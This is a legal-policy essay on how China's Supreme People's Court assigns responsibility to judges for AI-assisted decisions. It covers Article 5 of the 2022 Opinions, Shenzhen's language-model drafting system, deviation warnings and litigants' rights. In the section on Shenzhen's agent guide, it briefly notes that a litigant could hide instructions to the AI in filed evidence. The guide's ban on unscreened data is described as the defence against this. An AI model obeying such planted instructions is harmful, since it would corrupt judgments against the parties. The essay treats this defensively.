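# Judges' responsibility for AI-assisted decisions under the rules of China's Supreme People's Court

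## The 2022 rule and the court's case for holding judges responsible

The Supreme People's Court is China's highest court. It hears some cases itself but mainly directs the courts below it. It took 29,154 new cases in 2025, while courts nationwide handled 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases, according to its annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), which its president, Zhang Jun, delivered to the national legislature on 9 March 2026. Under that load, Chinese courts have turned to software. Zheng (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, a study of technology companies' role in judicial AI, lists case-handling assistants in Shanghai, Beijing, Jiangsu, Hebei and Chongqing.

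On 8 December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (the 2022 Opinions) on how courts should regulate and expand their use of AI. The central rule is that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases, and that whoever decides a case is responsible for the result. Zhang restated AI's auxiliary role in the March 2026 work report.

### What an "opinion" of the court weighs

The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make statutes. The Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations, which rank below statutes and set out how courts must apply them. These interpretations have legal force, and judges may cite them as the basis of a judgment. The court issued 15 in 2025. Lower courts may not issue any (Zhu and Finder, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*).

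Opinions belong to a looser class. The Supreme People's Court (2015) listed an earlier set of reform opinions in its gazette under "Judicial Documents", separately from "Judicial Interpretations". Interpretations also carry the document prefix Fa Shi, while the 2022 Opinions are numbered Fa Fa [2022] No. 33. The legal portal China Justice Observer reproduces the court's English version, *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022), and files it as "judicial policy".

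Lower courts have good reason to follow such a document because it comes from the court that supervises them. A litigant, however, would struggle to base a claim on the 2022 Opinions alone. According to the University of Oxford's *China*, a country page in an atlas of AI in justice systems, China also has no dedicated legislation on the subject.

The judge's duty to answer for decisions has a firmer basis because it is set out in statute. The Organic Law of the People's Courts, as revised in 2018, requires courts to operate a judicial responsibility system, and the Judges Law, as revised in 2019, sets out when a judge faces discipline. The 2022 Opinions add a policy on AI to these statutory rules, which would still apply if the Supreme People's Court withdrew the policy.

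### Article 5, clause by clause

Most of the 20 articles promote AI. The court wanted a largely complete judicial AI system by 2025 and AI support for every stage of a case by 2030. Article 8 calls for software that helps to review evidence, find similar cases, and draft and check legal documents. Articles 3 to 7 balance this with five principles: security and legality, fairness and justice, support for adjudication, transparency and credibility, and respect for public order and good customs. The third, also called the auxiliary role principle and set out in Article 5, matters most for judges' responsibility.

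The article opens by affirming AI's supporting role and the decision-making right of "users". The court does not define this word, which appears again at the end of the article in a right to decline or stop using AI assistance. The article then prohibits AI from replacing the judge in deciding cases, whatever level technology reaches. The court's English version is clumsier ("disregarding technology advancement") but has the same meaning. Importantly, the ban has no expiry condition, so a court could not avoid it by showing that a new model makes fewer mistakes than its judges do.

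The next clause limits AI output to a reference, either for adjudication or for the supervision and management of adjudication. Under the second use, a judge's superiors may consult AI output about the judge's work, as they do with deviation warnings, which are software alerts that a judgment departs from the pattern of similar cases. The court does not say in either language what treating something as a reference involves. On the face of the text, a judge who skims a draft and signs it has used it as a reference, and so has a judge who reads it line by line.

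The next three short clauses concern people, and the Chinese and English versions differ. In Chinese, decisions must always be made by *shenpan renyuan*, adjudicating personnel, which means individual people and includes the lay assessors who sit with judges on some panels. The English version has "the judicature", which could mean the judiciary as an institution. The Chinese text then reserves the power to decide to the *shenpan zuzhi*, the adjudicating body: the single judge, the collegial panel or the court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges that settles the hardest cases. The English version has "adjudicative authorities", which a reader might take to mean courts in general. A court that let software decide and then formally approved the result could claim to satisfy the English wording, but not the Chinese, which requires a particular judge or panel to hold and use the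 power.

On responsibility, by contrast, the English wording is stronger than the Chinese. The Chinese clause places judicial responsibility "ultimately" on the decision-maker. The English version adds "all", so that "all judicial accountability ultimately falls on the decision-maker". The Chinese text, which governs, does not exclude others from sharing responsibility.

Article 5 specifies no sanction or standard of fault. Both are in the older rules that the term "judicial responsibility" refers to.

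### The judicial responsibility system

Before the reforms of the last decade, court presidents and division heads routinely approved judgments in cases they had not heard, so it was hard to say who was responsible when a judgment proved wrong. China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on improving judicial responsibility system* (2015) reports that in September 2015 He Xiaorong, who directed the Supreme People's Court's judicial reform office, linked misjudged cases to defects in the way courts ran trials. The court's *最高人民法院关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见* (2015) set out the remedy in 48 articles on improving the judicial responsibility system. Their guiding principle is that those who hear a case should decide it, and those who decide should answer for it. The articles first applied only to pilot courts. Courts nationwide took up the reform after a national conference in July 2016, according to China Daily's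 *Key changes to China's judicial system since 2012* (2017). Two years later the court still found uneven implementation in some places, and it issued its *关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见* (2018) to have the reform carried out more fully.

Under the 2015 opinions, a judge who hears a case alone signs the judgment alone, and the members of a panel each sign in turn. The court can then issue the judgment. Presidents and division heads no longer review and sign judgments in cases they did not hear, unless the adjudication committee decided the case (Article 6).

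Article 25 makes judges responsible for the quality of their cases for life, but the next paragraph limits when they are liable for unlawful adjudication. A judge must have either broken the law on purpose or, through gross negligence, caused a wrong decision with serious consequences. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and neither is gross negligence that does little harm. The Judges Law has the same two standards.

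*法官责任的层次及展开*, an article in a Chinese law journal on the layers of judges' responsibility, distinguishes responsibility as the duties of a judge's office, which bind unconditionally, from responsibility as the adverse consequences of breaching them. Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions does not separate the two. Every judge who signs an AI draft has these duties, but far fewer will ever suffer consequences.

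Article 28 of the 2015 opinions narrows the field further. Where a court reopens a final case and changes the result, nobody may treat the original judgment as a punishable error if the cause was, among other things:

- a different reading of a legal provision that the judge can reasonably explain within professional understanding;
- a disputed view of the basic facts that the judge can explain under the rules of evidence;
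- new evidence;
- a revision of the law or a change of policy.

A residual clause covers other situations in which a judge who performed the office lawfully should not answer.

Panel members are jointly responsible for facts and law, but each member's share of any discipline depends on their conduct, the opinion they voiced, and their degree of fault. If the adjudication committee wrongly overrules a panel, the committee members in the majority are responsible and the panel is not. If the committee upholds a panel's wrong view, the panel and that majority are responsible together. A panel that hid key evidence from the committee is responsible for the result, though committee members may still bear part of the responsibility. Judges' assistants may draft judgments under a judge's guidance and are responsible for their own part of the work, as is any judge with a duty to check it (Article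 32). This is the closest parallel in the rules to an AI draft, but it assumes that the drafter is a person with duties.

Court presidents and division heads keep a supervisory role. They may not express a view on how to decide a case they did not hear, except in the adjudication committee or meetings of specialist judges. But they may ask for a report on progress and on the panel's conclusions in four kinds of case: group disputes that could affect social stability, difficult cases with a large public impact, cases that may conflict with earlier judgments, and cases in which someone has accused the judge of unlawful conduct. Finder and Papagianneas, in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, describe all four as politically or socially sensitive. Even in these cases, court leaders may not change the panel's conclusion themselves. They can send the case to the specialist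 judges or the committee, and the file must show that they did so. They are held responsible under the rules for managing officials if they neglect or abuse their supervisory role, intentionally or through gross negligence, and this leads to a wrong decision with serious consequences (Article 27).

Practice has since moved back towards review by court leaders. The Supreme People's Court reports that in 2025 presidents and division heads examined 14.163 million cases under a review procedure called *yuehe*, equal to about 39 per cent of all the trial and enforcement cases that courts closed that year. Zhu and Finder note that Zhang Jun distinguishes *yuehe* from the old system of approval. Still, a judgment that two people have looked at is less clearly the work of one, and the 2015 opinions, which predate review on this scale, contain little on how the two should share responsibility for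 an error.

Discipline begins in the judge's own court. The president or the departments that supervise trials raise the matter, an internal department investigates, and the judge has a right to know the case, answer it and bring evidence. If the investigators find grounds, the file goes through the court president to a provincial disciplinary committee, where the high court's investigators must prove both the unlawful act and the judge's fault. The committee recommends a sanction, an exemption or a finding of no responsibility. Under the Judges Law, at least half of the committee's members must be judges, and the committee classes the conduct as intentional breach, gross negligence, ordinary negligence or no breach before the court decides. Sanctions range from suspension and delayed promotion to removal, which requires a vote of the local people's congress or its standing committee. Suspected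 crimes go to the criminal authorities.

Zhou (2016), in *司法责任制改革中的法官问责*, found the standards for accountability in the 2015 opinions unclear and their scope badly defined, and called for a separate statute on judicial discipline. It is hard to tell how often judges are held responsible under the negligence rule. According to Zhang's March 2026 report, investigators dealt with 9 staff of the Supreme People's Court and 995 in local courts for abusing judicial power, but these are corruption figures, with no separate number for judges held responsible for careless mistakes.

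### The court's reasons

The court's drafters also publish commentaries on some documents, usually under the heading "understanding and application" (理解与适用). Searches for that heading found no commentary on the 2022 Opinions, so this section draws the court's reasons from its other statements.

When the court released the document, it spoke mostly of benefits. *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022) reports that the court said AI would relieve judges of trivial work and give the public easier access to judicial services. The court also wanted AI to spot irregularities in how judges handle cases. These benefits support using AI as an assistant but don't explain why it should never be more than that.

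In September 2025, Liu Guixiang, a judge of the court, said that final decisions must rest with humans because AI brings risks of bias, opacity and privacy leaks, as Yoo (2025) reports in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*. These risks are serious, but they are defects of particular systems, and engineers may reduce them. They therefore support banning AI from replacing judges only until the defects are gone, whereas Article 5 bans replacement at any level of technology. Similarly, *司法人工智能应用定位的审视与重塑*, a Chinese paper on the proper position of judicial AI, accepts that AI's role as an assistant is fairly reasonable for now, but traces that role in part to a theory of technical limits that the paper describes as biased.

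In March 2026, Zhang Jun said that courts should develop AI systems steadily and prudently and keep them in an auxiliary position, and that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called this a red line. Zhang's formulation does not depend on defects in AI. He gave it a single sentence and no argument, but the responsibility system suggests one. A 2017 white paper from the court, which appears in China Daily's *China issues white paper on judicial reform of Chinese courts* (2017), treats it as a requirement of justice that whoever tries a case has the power to decide it and answers for the decision. The 2015 opinions likewise aim to strengthen the judge's first-hand experience of the case. On this view, hearing, deciding and answering belong together because a person who has to answer for a decision has a reason to listen, and it is fair to make them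 answer only if the decision was really theirs.

Software cannot be held responsible for a decision as a judge can. It cannot form an intent or be grossly negligent, it has no office to lose, and a disciplinary committee cannot hear its defence. If AI decided cases, either nobody would answer for the decisions or a judge would answer for a decision made by somebody else's product, which is close to the arrangement the 2015 reform set out to end. More accurate software would not solve this problem, because it still could not be held responsible. The court has not published the argument in this form, but it is the best available explanation for why the rule applies however far the technology advances.

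I think the court's argument is incomplete. The law often makes people answer for things they did not choose, as employers do for employees. A legislature could let AI decide small claims and make the court pay for every error. The argument supports making a human answer for a decision, but requiring that human to make the decision depends on a further premise, that it is unfair to blame people for what they did not choose. China's system accepts that premise, since it punishes fault and not mere error. But this also leaves a gap, because a judge who relies on a tool that is nearly always right may not be grossly negligent when it is wrong. The person on whom responsibility "ultimately" falls would then suffer no consequence.

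### A repealed provision in a signed judgment

Suppose a lender sues a borrower and the borrower's friend over a loan from 2024. The friend signed as guarantor, but the contract does not specify the type of guarantee. A single judge hears the case and asks the court's AI system for a draft. The draft cites Article 19 of the Guarantee Law, under which an unspecified guarantee makes the guarantor jointly liable with the borrower. That law lapsed on 1 January 2021, when the Civil Code took effect. Article 686 of the Code reverses the presumption, so the lender must normally pursue the borrower's property first. The judge does not notice the error and signs the draft.

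The judge is responsible for a judgment drafted with AI. Under Article 29 of the Supreme People's Court's 2015 opinions, a judge sitting alone bears full responsibility for the facts and law, and under Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions, an AI draft is only a reference. If a judge's assistant prompted the system and passed on the text, the assistant might be responsible for that part of the work, but the judge would still be responsible for checking it. On a panel, the judge in charge of the case and the colleagues who reviewed and signed the judgment would share responsibility according to their fault.

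If the friend appeals within 15 days of service, as the Civil Procedure Law allows, the appeal court can correct the application of law and change the judgment, so that the friend pays only what the lender cannot recover from the borrower. The court need not ask who or what wrote the draft, because AI drafting is not in itself a ground of appeal. If the draft had cited a repealed article whose rule the Civil Code kept, the outcome would still have been right, and the appeal court could correct the citation and uphold the judgment. Discipline is unlikely in either case, because the first judgment never took effect and serious consequences are therefore hard to find. The error may still count against the judge in the performance file that every court keeps.

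If the friend does not appeal and loses a flat to enforcement, the case can still be reopened, because applying a law no longer in force, with a wrong result, is a recognised ground for reopening a final civil case. The court can then replace the judgment and order the lender to return what it received, though this may not recover a flat that a third party has bought. The negligence rule in Article 26 also becomes relevant. It covers gross negligence that puts an error into the operative part of a judgment, with serious consequences, and an order for joint liability is in the operative part. The exemptions do not fit well, because professionals do not reasonably differ on whether a statute is still in force, and the exemption for revised law is most naturally read as referring to changes after the judgment.

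The judge's responsibility then depends on whether signing without checking the citation was gross negligence. Investigators would argue that checking whether a law is in force takes a minute and is a core part of the job. The judge would reply that the court supplied the system, that it had been reliable, and that the caseload left no time, and might invoke the residual exemption. The investigators seem to have the stronger argument if the law was a statute repealed years earlier, but their argument would be weaker if it was an obscure regulation that changed last month. The 2015 opinions give no guidance on whether relying on software counts as an excuse or an aggravating fact.

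### Where the rules stop

The court's account of responsibility does not mention the company that built the system. The 2015 opinions cover judges, court leaders and court staff. Article 7 of the 2022 Opinions calls for a mechanism to investigate responsibility for ethical risks, but the court did not specify whose responsibility. Zhang Jun's statement that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility excludes suppliers from the disciplinary system but does not affect any liability they might have in contract or tort. The Supreme People's Court issued further opinions on AI in September 2026 (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026), but these govern lawsuits about AI, not the courts' own use of it.

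Zheng regards the omission as more than technical, arguing that the companies that build and run these systems also, in substance, control procedure and take part in adjudication. Zheng proposes to confine them to a limited role under technical standards and supervision. If Zheng's description of the companies is right, they have real influence over judgments but fall outside a system whose purpose is to tie influence to responsibility.

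The court's own managers are in a similar position. A court president who buys a poor system, or presses judges to use it, has arguably done more than the judge to make the error in the guarantee case likely. Article 27 applies to leaders who fail in supervising and managing adjudication, but neither the 2015 opinions nor the 2022 Opinions settle whether choosing software counts as managing adjudication.

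## Whether judges keep real control when AI drafts the reasoning

Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions lets judges use AI output only as a reference, but it sets no minimum for how closely they must read it. Shenzhen is the best test of this rule in practice, since judges there have used a language model since 2024 to draft the part of a judgment that explains why one side wins.

### How the Shenzhen system works

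The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. The court helped pay for it and assigned 11 judges to it full time, who worked much like product managers at a technology firm. These details come from Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project since its early days. The developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on statutes, judicial interpretations, published judgments and legal scholarship. The system went live on 28 June 2024 for civil and commercial cases and later expanded to criminal and administrative ones. By mid-2026, judges had used it in more than 600,000 cases.

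The system summarises the facts and identifies the disputed issues from the parties' pleadings and evidence. It also suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court thinks is most useful to less experienced judges. Its core function is to draft reasoning. The judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge then revises the draft and completes the judgment. In 2026 the court added an agent (a program that plans its own steps) that answers judges' questions using the case file.

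Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this three-step pattern typical and expect it to last however far the technology advances, because judges remain accountable. Liu visited about twenty local judges and developers between July and November 2024. Many judges had resisted the system because it took effort to learn, but most accepted it after trying it. A senior judge who handles complicated company disputes told Liu that even careful notes can miss a detail, whereas the AI does not forget. Judges who deal with small loans saw little point in the system because their cases need little reasoning. Opinions differed on whether it could handle the most complex cases.

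Interviews of this kind show how judges describe their work, not how often they rewrite a draft or abandon a preliminary decision, and these began within weeks of the launch. Liu is also close to the project. According to the University of Hong Kong staff profile *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, Liu founded the legal data group at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, which later worked with the court on a guide that Liu co-drafted. Liu's doubts about the system therefore deserve more weight than the reassurances.

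### Deciding before the machine writes

Defenders of the Shenzhen model argue that if the judge has chosen the result before the model writes anything, the software only explains a human decision. Schlegel, an American judge, gives a reason to care about this order in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, which warns judges that AI can magnify their confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The danger is greatest if they use it before reading the record and hearing the arguments.

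But the three steps describe only the drafting function. By the time a Shenzhen judge forms a preliminary view, the system may already have summarised the facts, picked out the disputed issues and suggested what to ask. If the summary leaves out a weak point in the claimant's evidence, the judge may never raise it at the hearing. The AI can therefore influence the decision even when the judge makes it before the AI drafts the reasoning.

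Liu's other defence is practical. Many judges in China and abroad already use commercial chatbots such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT in private, which risks leaks and invented content, so courts would do better to give them a secure system of their own. An American judge writing in Judicature about using generative AI in chambers similarly tells colleagues to be cautious about uploading confidential or privileged material. This is a good argument that a court's own system is safer than a commercial one, but it does not settle how much a judge should hand over to either.

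Liu also considers the risk of invented law very low, because the Shenzhen system retrieves text from an authoritative legal database before it writes. According to Liu, many judges who use the system agree. But retrieval does not prevent every legal error, because a system could accurately retrieve the repealed provision from the loan example above if the database still listed it as in force.

### The echo of bias

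The main objection to the three steps also comes from Liu and colleagues. A judge who has to write out the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they do not hold up. A model given the decision as its instruction will select information and build a well-organised argument to support it. The judge then reads a persuasive case for what they already thought. They call this an "echo of bias" and suspect that it grows stronger as models write better.

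The evidence for the echo is thin so far. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges gave mixed results, and in June 2026 Liu told Yicai that the idea still lacked sufficient proof and was more of a researcher's worry.

Judges who work without AI are also prone to bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites studies that found confirmation bias, anchoring on irrelevant numbers and hindsight bias in judges or jurors. It also cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied extremely from judge to judge, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. So the echo matters only to the extent that AI drafts make judges' decisions worse than they would be without AI.

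Models may add biases of their own. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the facts of Chinese cases and found bias and inconsistency. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference. The tests predate the models of late 2026, but they give courts reason not to assume that upgrading will solve the problem.

### Experiments with AI advice

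The largest experiment on judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The researchers compared districts by how many of their judges were in the first group. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3 per cent above the average. Appeal rates fell slightly, and writing quality rose slightly by the researchers' measures.

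These results are evidence against the fear that AI help must make judges careless. However, an appeal rate is a rough measure of error, because it misses mistakes that the losing party doesn't notice or can't afford to contest. Judges with specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with the general course, and the training shifted their use towards improving and summarising text and away from generating whole documents or asking open-ended legal questions. The core function of Shenzhen's system is to generate a whole section of the judgment, so the Pakistani results give it only partial support.

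Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, looked more directly at checking. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The researchers had 66 law students review debt cases from Los Angeles against a list of legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that recommended an answer and cited supporting passages. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest on tasks that required searching through many documents, where students with the assistant made up to 62 per cent fewer errors.

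The citations were meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Worledge and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with free-form explanations, and less likely when they could check the explanations against evidence. A draft judgment in fluent prose is closer to a free-form explanation unless each finding links back to the case file. A gain in average accuracy can also hide some harm, since users may do better overall while accepting a few wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

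The students had more time than court staff do. The researchers estimate that research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case, whereas trained assistants who applied the same requirements for the study needed 14.1 minutes. Under this caseload, human reviewers were already missing defects before any AI was involved. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented it altogether.

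The sceptics' argument about Shenzhen is strongest on caseload. William Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that, by the court's own figures, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. That is about three cases every working day, including the reading, the hearing and the judgment. Soon after the launch, between July and September, civil and commercial judges resolved 49 cases a month, up from 33 the year before, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

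These figures compare caseloads before and after AI was introduced, with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the rise was due to AI. The Pakistani experiment, which had a comparison group, found a far smaller gain. Whatever caused the rise, a judge with 744 cases has less time to check each draft than a judge with 495. If the court comes to treat the higher number as normal, the third step, in which the judge revises the draft, is the easiest to shorten.

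### Software that supervises the judge

Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions permits the use of AI for supervision. Article 10 builds on this by encouraging courts to use AI in managing their work, including through deviation warnings. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, list similar-case and sentencing references among the typical functions of court AI systems, along with procedural supervision and case evaluation. The same system can therefore advise a judge and help superiors assess that judge's work.

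Many courts, according to law professor Zheng Xi, have systems that first show the judge similar cases and later compare the judgment with a predicted result. Any warning from this comparison draws the attention of the court's leaders. Zheng argues, citing a 2017 account of practice in Suzhou, that judges under this pressure may adopt the system's view to avoid trouble. The prediction can also act as an anchor, pulling judges' decisions towards it even when they try to think for themselves.

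Deviation warnings can catch mistakes in sentence calculations and help courts give people in similar positions the similar treatment they can fairly claim. But a warning also gives court leaders an obvious reason to use their power to ask for a report on the case.

The judge is responsible for the decision either way, but the warning makes only a departure from the usual pattern risky. A judge who wrongly follows the pattern can point to many colleagues who did the same, while one who wrongly departs from it has ignored a recorded warning, which investigators might treat as a sign of gross negligence. Article 5 protects the judge's power to decide, but not from this pressure. Sending the warning only to the judge, before they sign the decision, would keep most of its value as a check for mistakes.

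### The suppliers' influence

The companies that build these tools have an influence that is less visible. Zheng Xi says it arises because judges find it hard to reject output that looks scientific, even when they have the final word. Suppliers could design algorithms that favour their own interests, or their engineers could build in prejudices. Courts often lack the expertise to detect this, and suppliers keep their methods confidential as trade secrets. The business is substantial, with iFlytek, one of the largest suppliers, earning 728 million yuan from its legal and public-security products in 2023.

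The evidence here shows opportunities for interference more than actual interference. Zheng Xi also reports that many judges complain that court software is unintelligent and are reluctant or refuse to use it, which limits any influence it might have. Shenzhen reduced its dependence on the supplier by assigning 11 of its own judges to the project. This shifted some influence to those judges, whose choices about how the system should frame issues and arguments now affect cases they never hear.

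Zheng Xi proposes that judges send technical requests through the court's administrative departments instead of dealing with suppliers directly, and that courts avoid exclusive contracts. Zheng also proposes that companies disclose methods that seriously affect the fairness of a case, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. Companies would have no role in some matters, such as deciding guilt in criminal cases.

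### Whether the auxiliary role is too narrow

Other scholars think the rule restricts AI too much. Xu and Park (2025), in *Review and reshaping of the application positioning of judicial artificial intelligence*, argue that AI in an auxiliary role cannot deliver the lighter workloads, more uniform sentences and fewer unlawful decisions that courts want from it. They propose that in simple criminal cases, AI would convict and sentence while the judge conducted an oral hearing. In ordinary cases, AI would supply sentencing norms and the judge would exercise discretion within them.

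Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) offers some evidence that software can be more consistent than judges. They gave GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had tried on 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, whereas the judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed. People who value uniformity will prefer the model's behaviour, but others consider mercy and attention to the person part of judging. The experiment cannot decide between these views.

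The results from Pakistan seem to show that an auxiliary tool can reduce workloads, but the experience of small-loan judges in Shenzhen partly supports the claim that it cannot. When a case needs little reasoning, software that drafts the reasoning saves little time, and only letting it decide the case would save much more. The judge would then hear the defendant while the software determined guilt, which would separate two tasks that the 2015 reform joined.

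Defenders of the present rule often answer such proposals by pointing to what AI cannot do. Liu told Yicai in June 2026 that AI could not yet judge facts and that this would remain difficult for a long time. In 2025 Zheng Xi described a scientific consensus that AI was still at a low level of intelligence, and concluded that courts should not use it to assess evidence or find facts while it fell short of what a fair trial requires.

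Claims that AI cannot handle evidence are already too broad. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built checks whether sworn declarations and account records prove a debt, working from court files that average about 55 pages and include scanned images. That is fact-finding from documents, even if a person makes the final decision. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Chinese courts use the 206 System, which originated in Shanghai, and similar platforms to analyse facts, standardise evidence checks and propose sentencing ranges. These examples don't show that a model can judge whether a nervous witness is lying, but a rule that depended on AI being unable to handle evidence would already be hard to defend. Liu's other argument, that a human has to answer for the judgment, is more durable.

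### From Shenzhen to a national rule

In May 2026 the Shenzhen court and three research partners issued a guide to AI agents in the justice system. Meng and Liu, who drafted it, warn in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026) that judicial power could become "hollowed out". They describe a judge who tells an agent to write the judgment, or who hands it the evidence and the fact-finding, and then signs the result of an automated chain of decisions.

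The guide contains four prohibitions. Courts must not:

- transfer decision-making powers to an agent;
- feed it data that nobody has screened;
- let it use tools that nobody has certified;
- bypass its security controls.

Under the first of these, the judge must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins. The software must block requests for a "one-click" conclusion and may not offer a suggested ruling instead. The ban on unscreened data addresses a risk specific to litigation, where a party could hide instructions to the AI in a document or image it files as evidence. Meng and Liu therefore advise against giving agents raw case materials.

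The guide also calls for systems to record the decision process as it happens. Such a record could show whether a judge rewrote a draft or signed it unchanged within a minute, which would give investigators firmer evidence than the word "reference". It could also give court leaders another way to monitor judges. However, the guide is advisory, and some of its drafters helped develop or promote the system it covers.

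The Supreme People's Court has built Shenzhen's functions into its national case-handling platform. Sina News' *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a report from a Guizhou broadcaster, said that 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were testing them as of 21 September 2026, and that a wider trial and then a gradual national roll-out would follow. It described the results as very good but gave no figures. The trial matters because these courts, unlike Shenzhen's, did not spend a year designing the tool around their own judges' habits. Liu expects the roll-out to be costly and doubts that it is worth the computing power in some central and western cities, where caseloads are lighter and fewer court files are fully digital.

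The Supreme People's Court is drafting national rules alongside the trial. On 20 November 2026 it reported on two meetings, chaired by Zhang Jun, about its draft Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication (the 2026 draft). Participants included legislators, lawyers, government officials and academics, among them Li Xueyao, who wrote the Shenzhen paper with Liu. They agreed that judges must lead and technology assist, that quality must come before efficiency, and that the tools should run inside the court's own platform on reliable data. They also warned against rushing ahead for publicity or to be first.

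Participants at the meetings agreed to hold judges firmly to their duty to decide and court leaders to their duty to supervise. Their agreement repeats the two halves of Article 5 but does not settle how a judge should respond when a supervisor's software produces a different result from the judge's.

Officials from central bodies wanted more definite rules. They proposed a separate chapter for red lines and prohibited uses, ethical testing before a system goes into operation, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. They also asked the court to distinguish generative AI from older data-analysis tools, which would matter for deviation warnings. One speaker among the deputies, academics and lawyers urged the court to consult more front-line judges, and another wanted wording that left room for future technology. The court did not say in its report which of these proposals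 it would adopt, and no final text had appeared by early December 2026.

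## What litigants must be told and whether they can refuse

A litigant who wants to know whether AI helped with their judgment, or to keep AI out of the case, can rely on two sentences in the 2022 Opinions, though neither mentions the parties to a case. The last sentence of Article 5 gives "all users" the right to choose whether to use judicial AI's assistance and to stop using it at any time. The last sentence of Article 6 requires an AI product's functions, performance and limits to be labelled and explained in an understandable way when a court puts it into use.

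### Who counts as a user

On a broad reading, a user is anyone whose case the software affects, so a defendant could refuse AI and the judge would have to work without it. On a narrow reading, a user is whoever operates a particular tool. A litigant could then stop using the chatbot on a court's website but could not prevent the judge from drafting with a language model, because the judge is the user of that model.

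The broad reading has some support in the text. Under Article 4, courts should give people in difficulty the help they need to take part in proceedings, and make AI services open to "all kinds of users" (各类用户) on equal terms. Article 5 uses the same Chinese phrase for the people who may decline AI, so litigants must be among the users. Article 11 confirms this by promoting tools for the public, such as question-and-answer services on litigation and software that estimates how a lawsuit might end.

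But using some of the court's tools does not make a litigant a user of all of them. Article 5 lets users choose whether to use AI assistance and leave an "interaction" (交互) with it, and a borrower whose judge asks a model for a draft is neither using the assistance nor interacting with the model. The article also opens with the user's right to make decisions, in a clause about adjudication, where the judge is the one who decides. The English version, which the court released together with the Chinese according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Policy on AI Judicial Application* (2023), fits this reading too. Its Article 3 translates a Chinese phrase about harmony between humans and machines as a friendly "interface between the user and AI", so the user there is the person interacting with the AI.

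The broad reading also creates a practical problem if the claimant wants AI because it is faster and the defendant refuses it. The 2022 Opinions don't say whose choice prevails, although the Supreme People's Court had already written detailed rules for a similar conflict in its Online Litigation Rules of 2021, a judicial interpretation. Under those rules, a court needs the parties' consent before it moves a step of the case online, and must first explain how the step works and what its legal consequences are. If only one side agrees, that side can take part online and the other in person. A party who changes their mind must tell the court within a reasonable time before the step takes place, and the court may then move the step offline if it sees no attempt to delay the case.

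China Justice Observer describes the 2022 Opinions as summing up experience that includes the rules on online litigation. The drafters therefore already had a detailed model of party consent. If they had meant to let litigants block a judge's use of software, they would probably have borrowed from that model. The University of Oxford paraphrases the right as a right to opt out of interactions with judicial AI services, which is closer to the narrow reading, but it does not discuss who holds the right.

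The narrow reading is therefore better, though its limits are unclear. Article 9 promotes software that automatically produces hearing records. A witness who speaks into such a system is arguably interacting with it, and might ask for a human clerk. The article also promotes software that sorts cases into simple and complex ones. This may affect how much attention a case gets, but litigants do not operate the software, so they have no interaction to leave. Even with a chatbot, the right to leave helps little unless a person at the court will answer the same question, and Article 5 does not require the court to provide one. Article 4's call for necessary help is the better basis for asking to speak to a person.

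The narrow reading benefits judges because a judge who may decline AI assistance can object when a court president makes the drafting system compulsory. But the right to decline probably does not extend to deviation warnings, because the judge's superiors operate that software. A judge who receives such a warning is, much like a litigant, subject to a tool that someone else has chosen to use.

### What Article 6 requires a court to explain

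The first part of Article 6 requires courts to keep each stage of a system open to review, evaluation and registration by the "relevant responsible bodies" (相关责任主体). This includes how the system collects data and the logic it uses to help with decisions. The English version translates the phrase as "relevant authoritative entities", which suggests regulators, while the Chinese could also cover others who carry responsibility for the system. Either phrase would have to be read broadly to include a defendant who wants to know why the software suggested a longer sentence.

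The second part, on explanation and labelling, is more useful to ordinary people, but it applies when a product goes into service and does not require notice in each case. A court could comply by showing judges a page on what the drafting model does badly. A description on the court's public website would help litigants more, but they would still not know whether the judge had used the model in their case. The University of Oxford also finds that the 2022 Opinions do not specify whether courts must tell the parties that AI was used.

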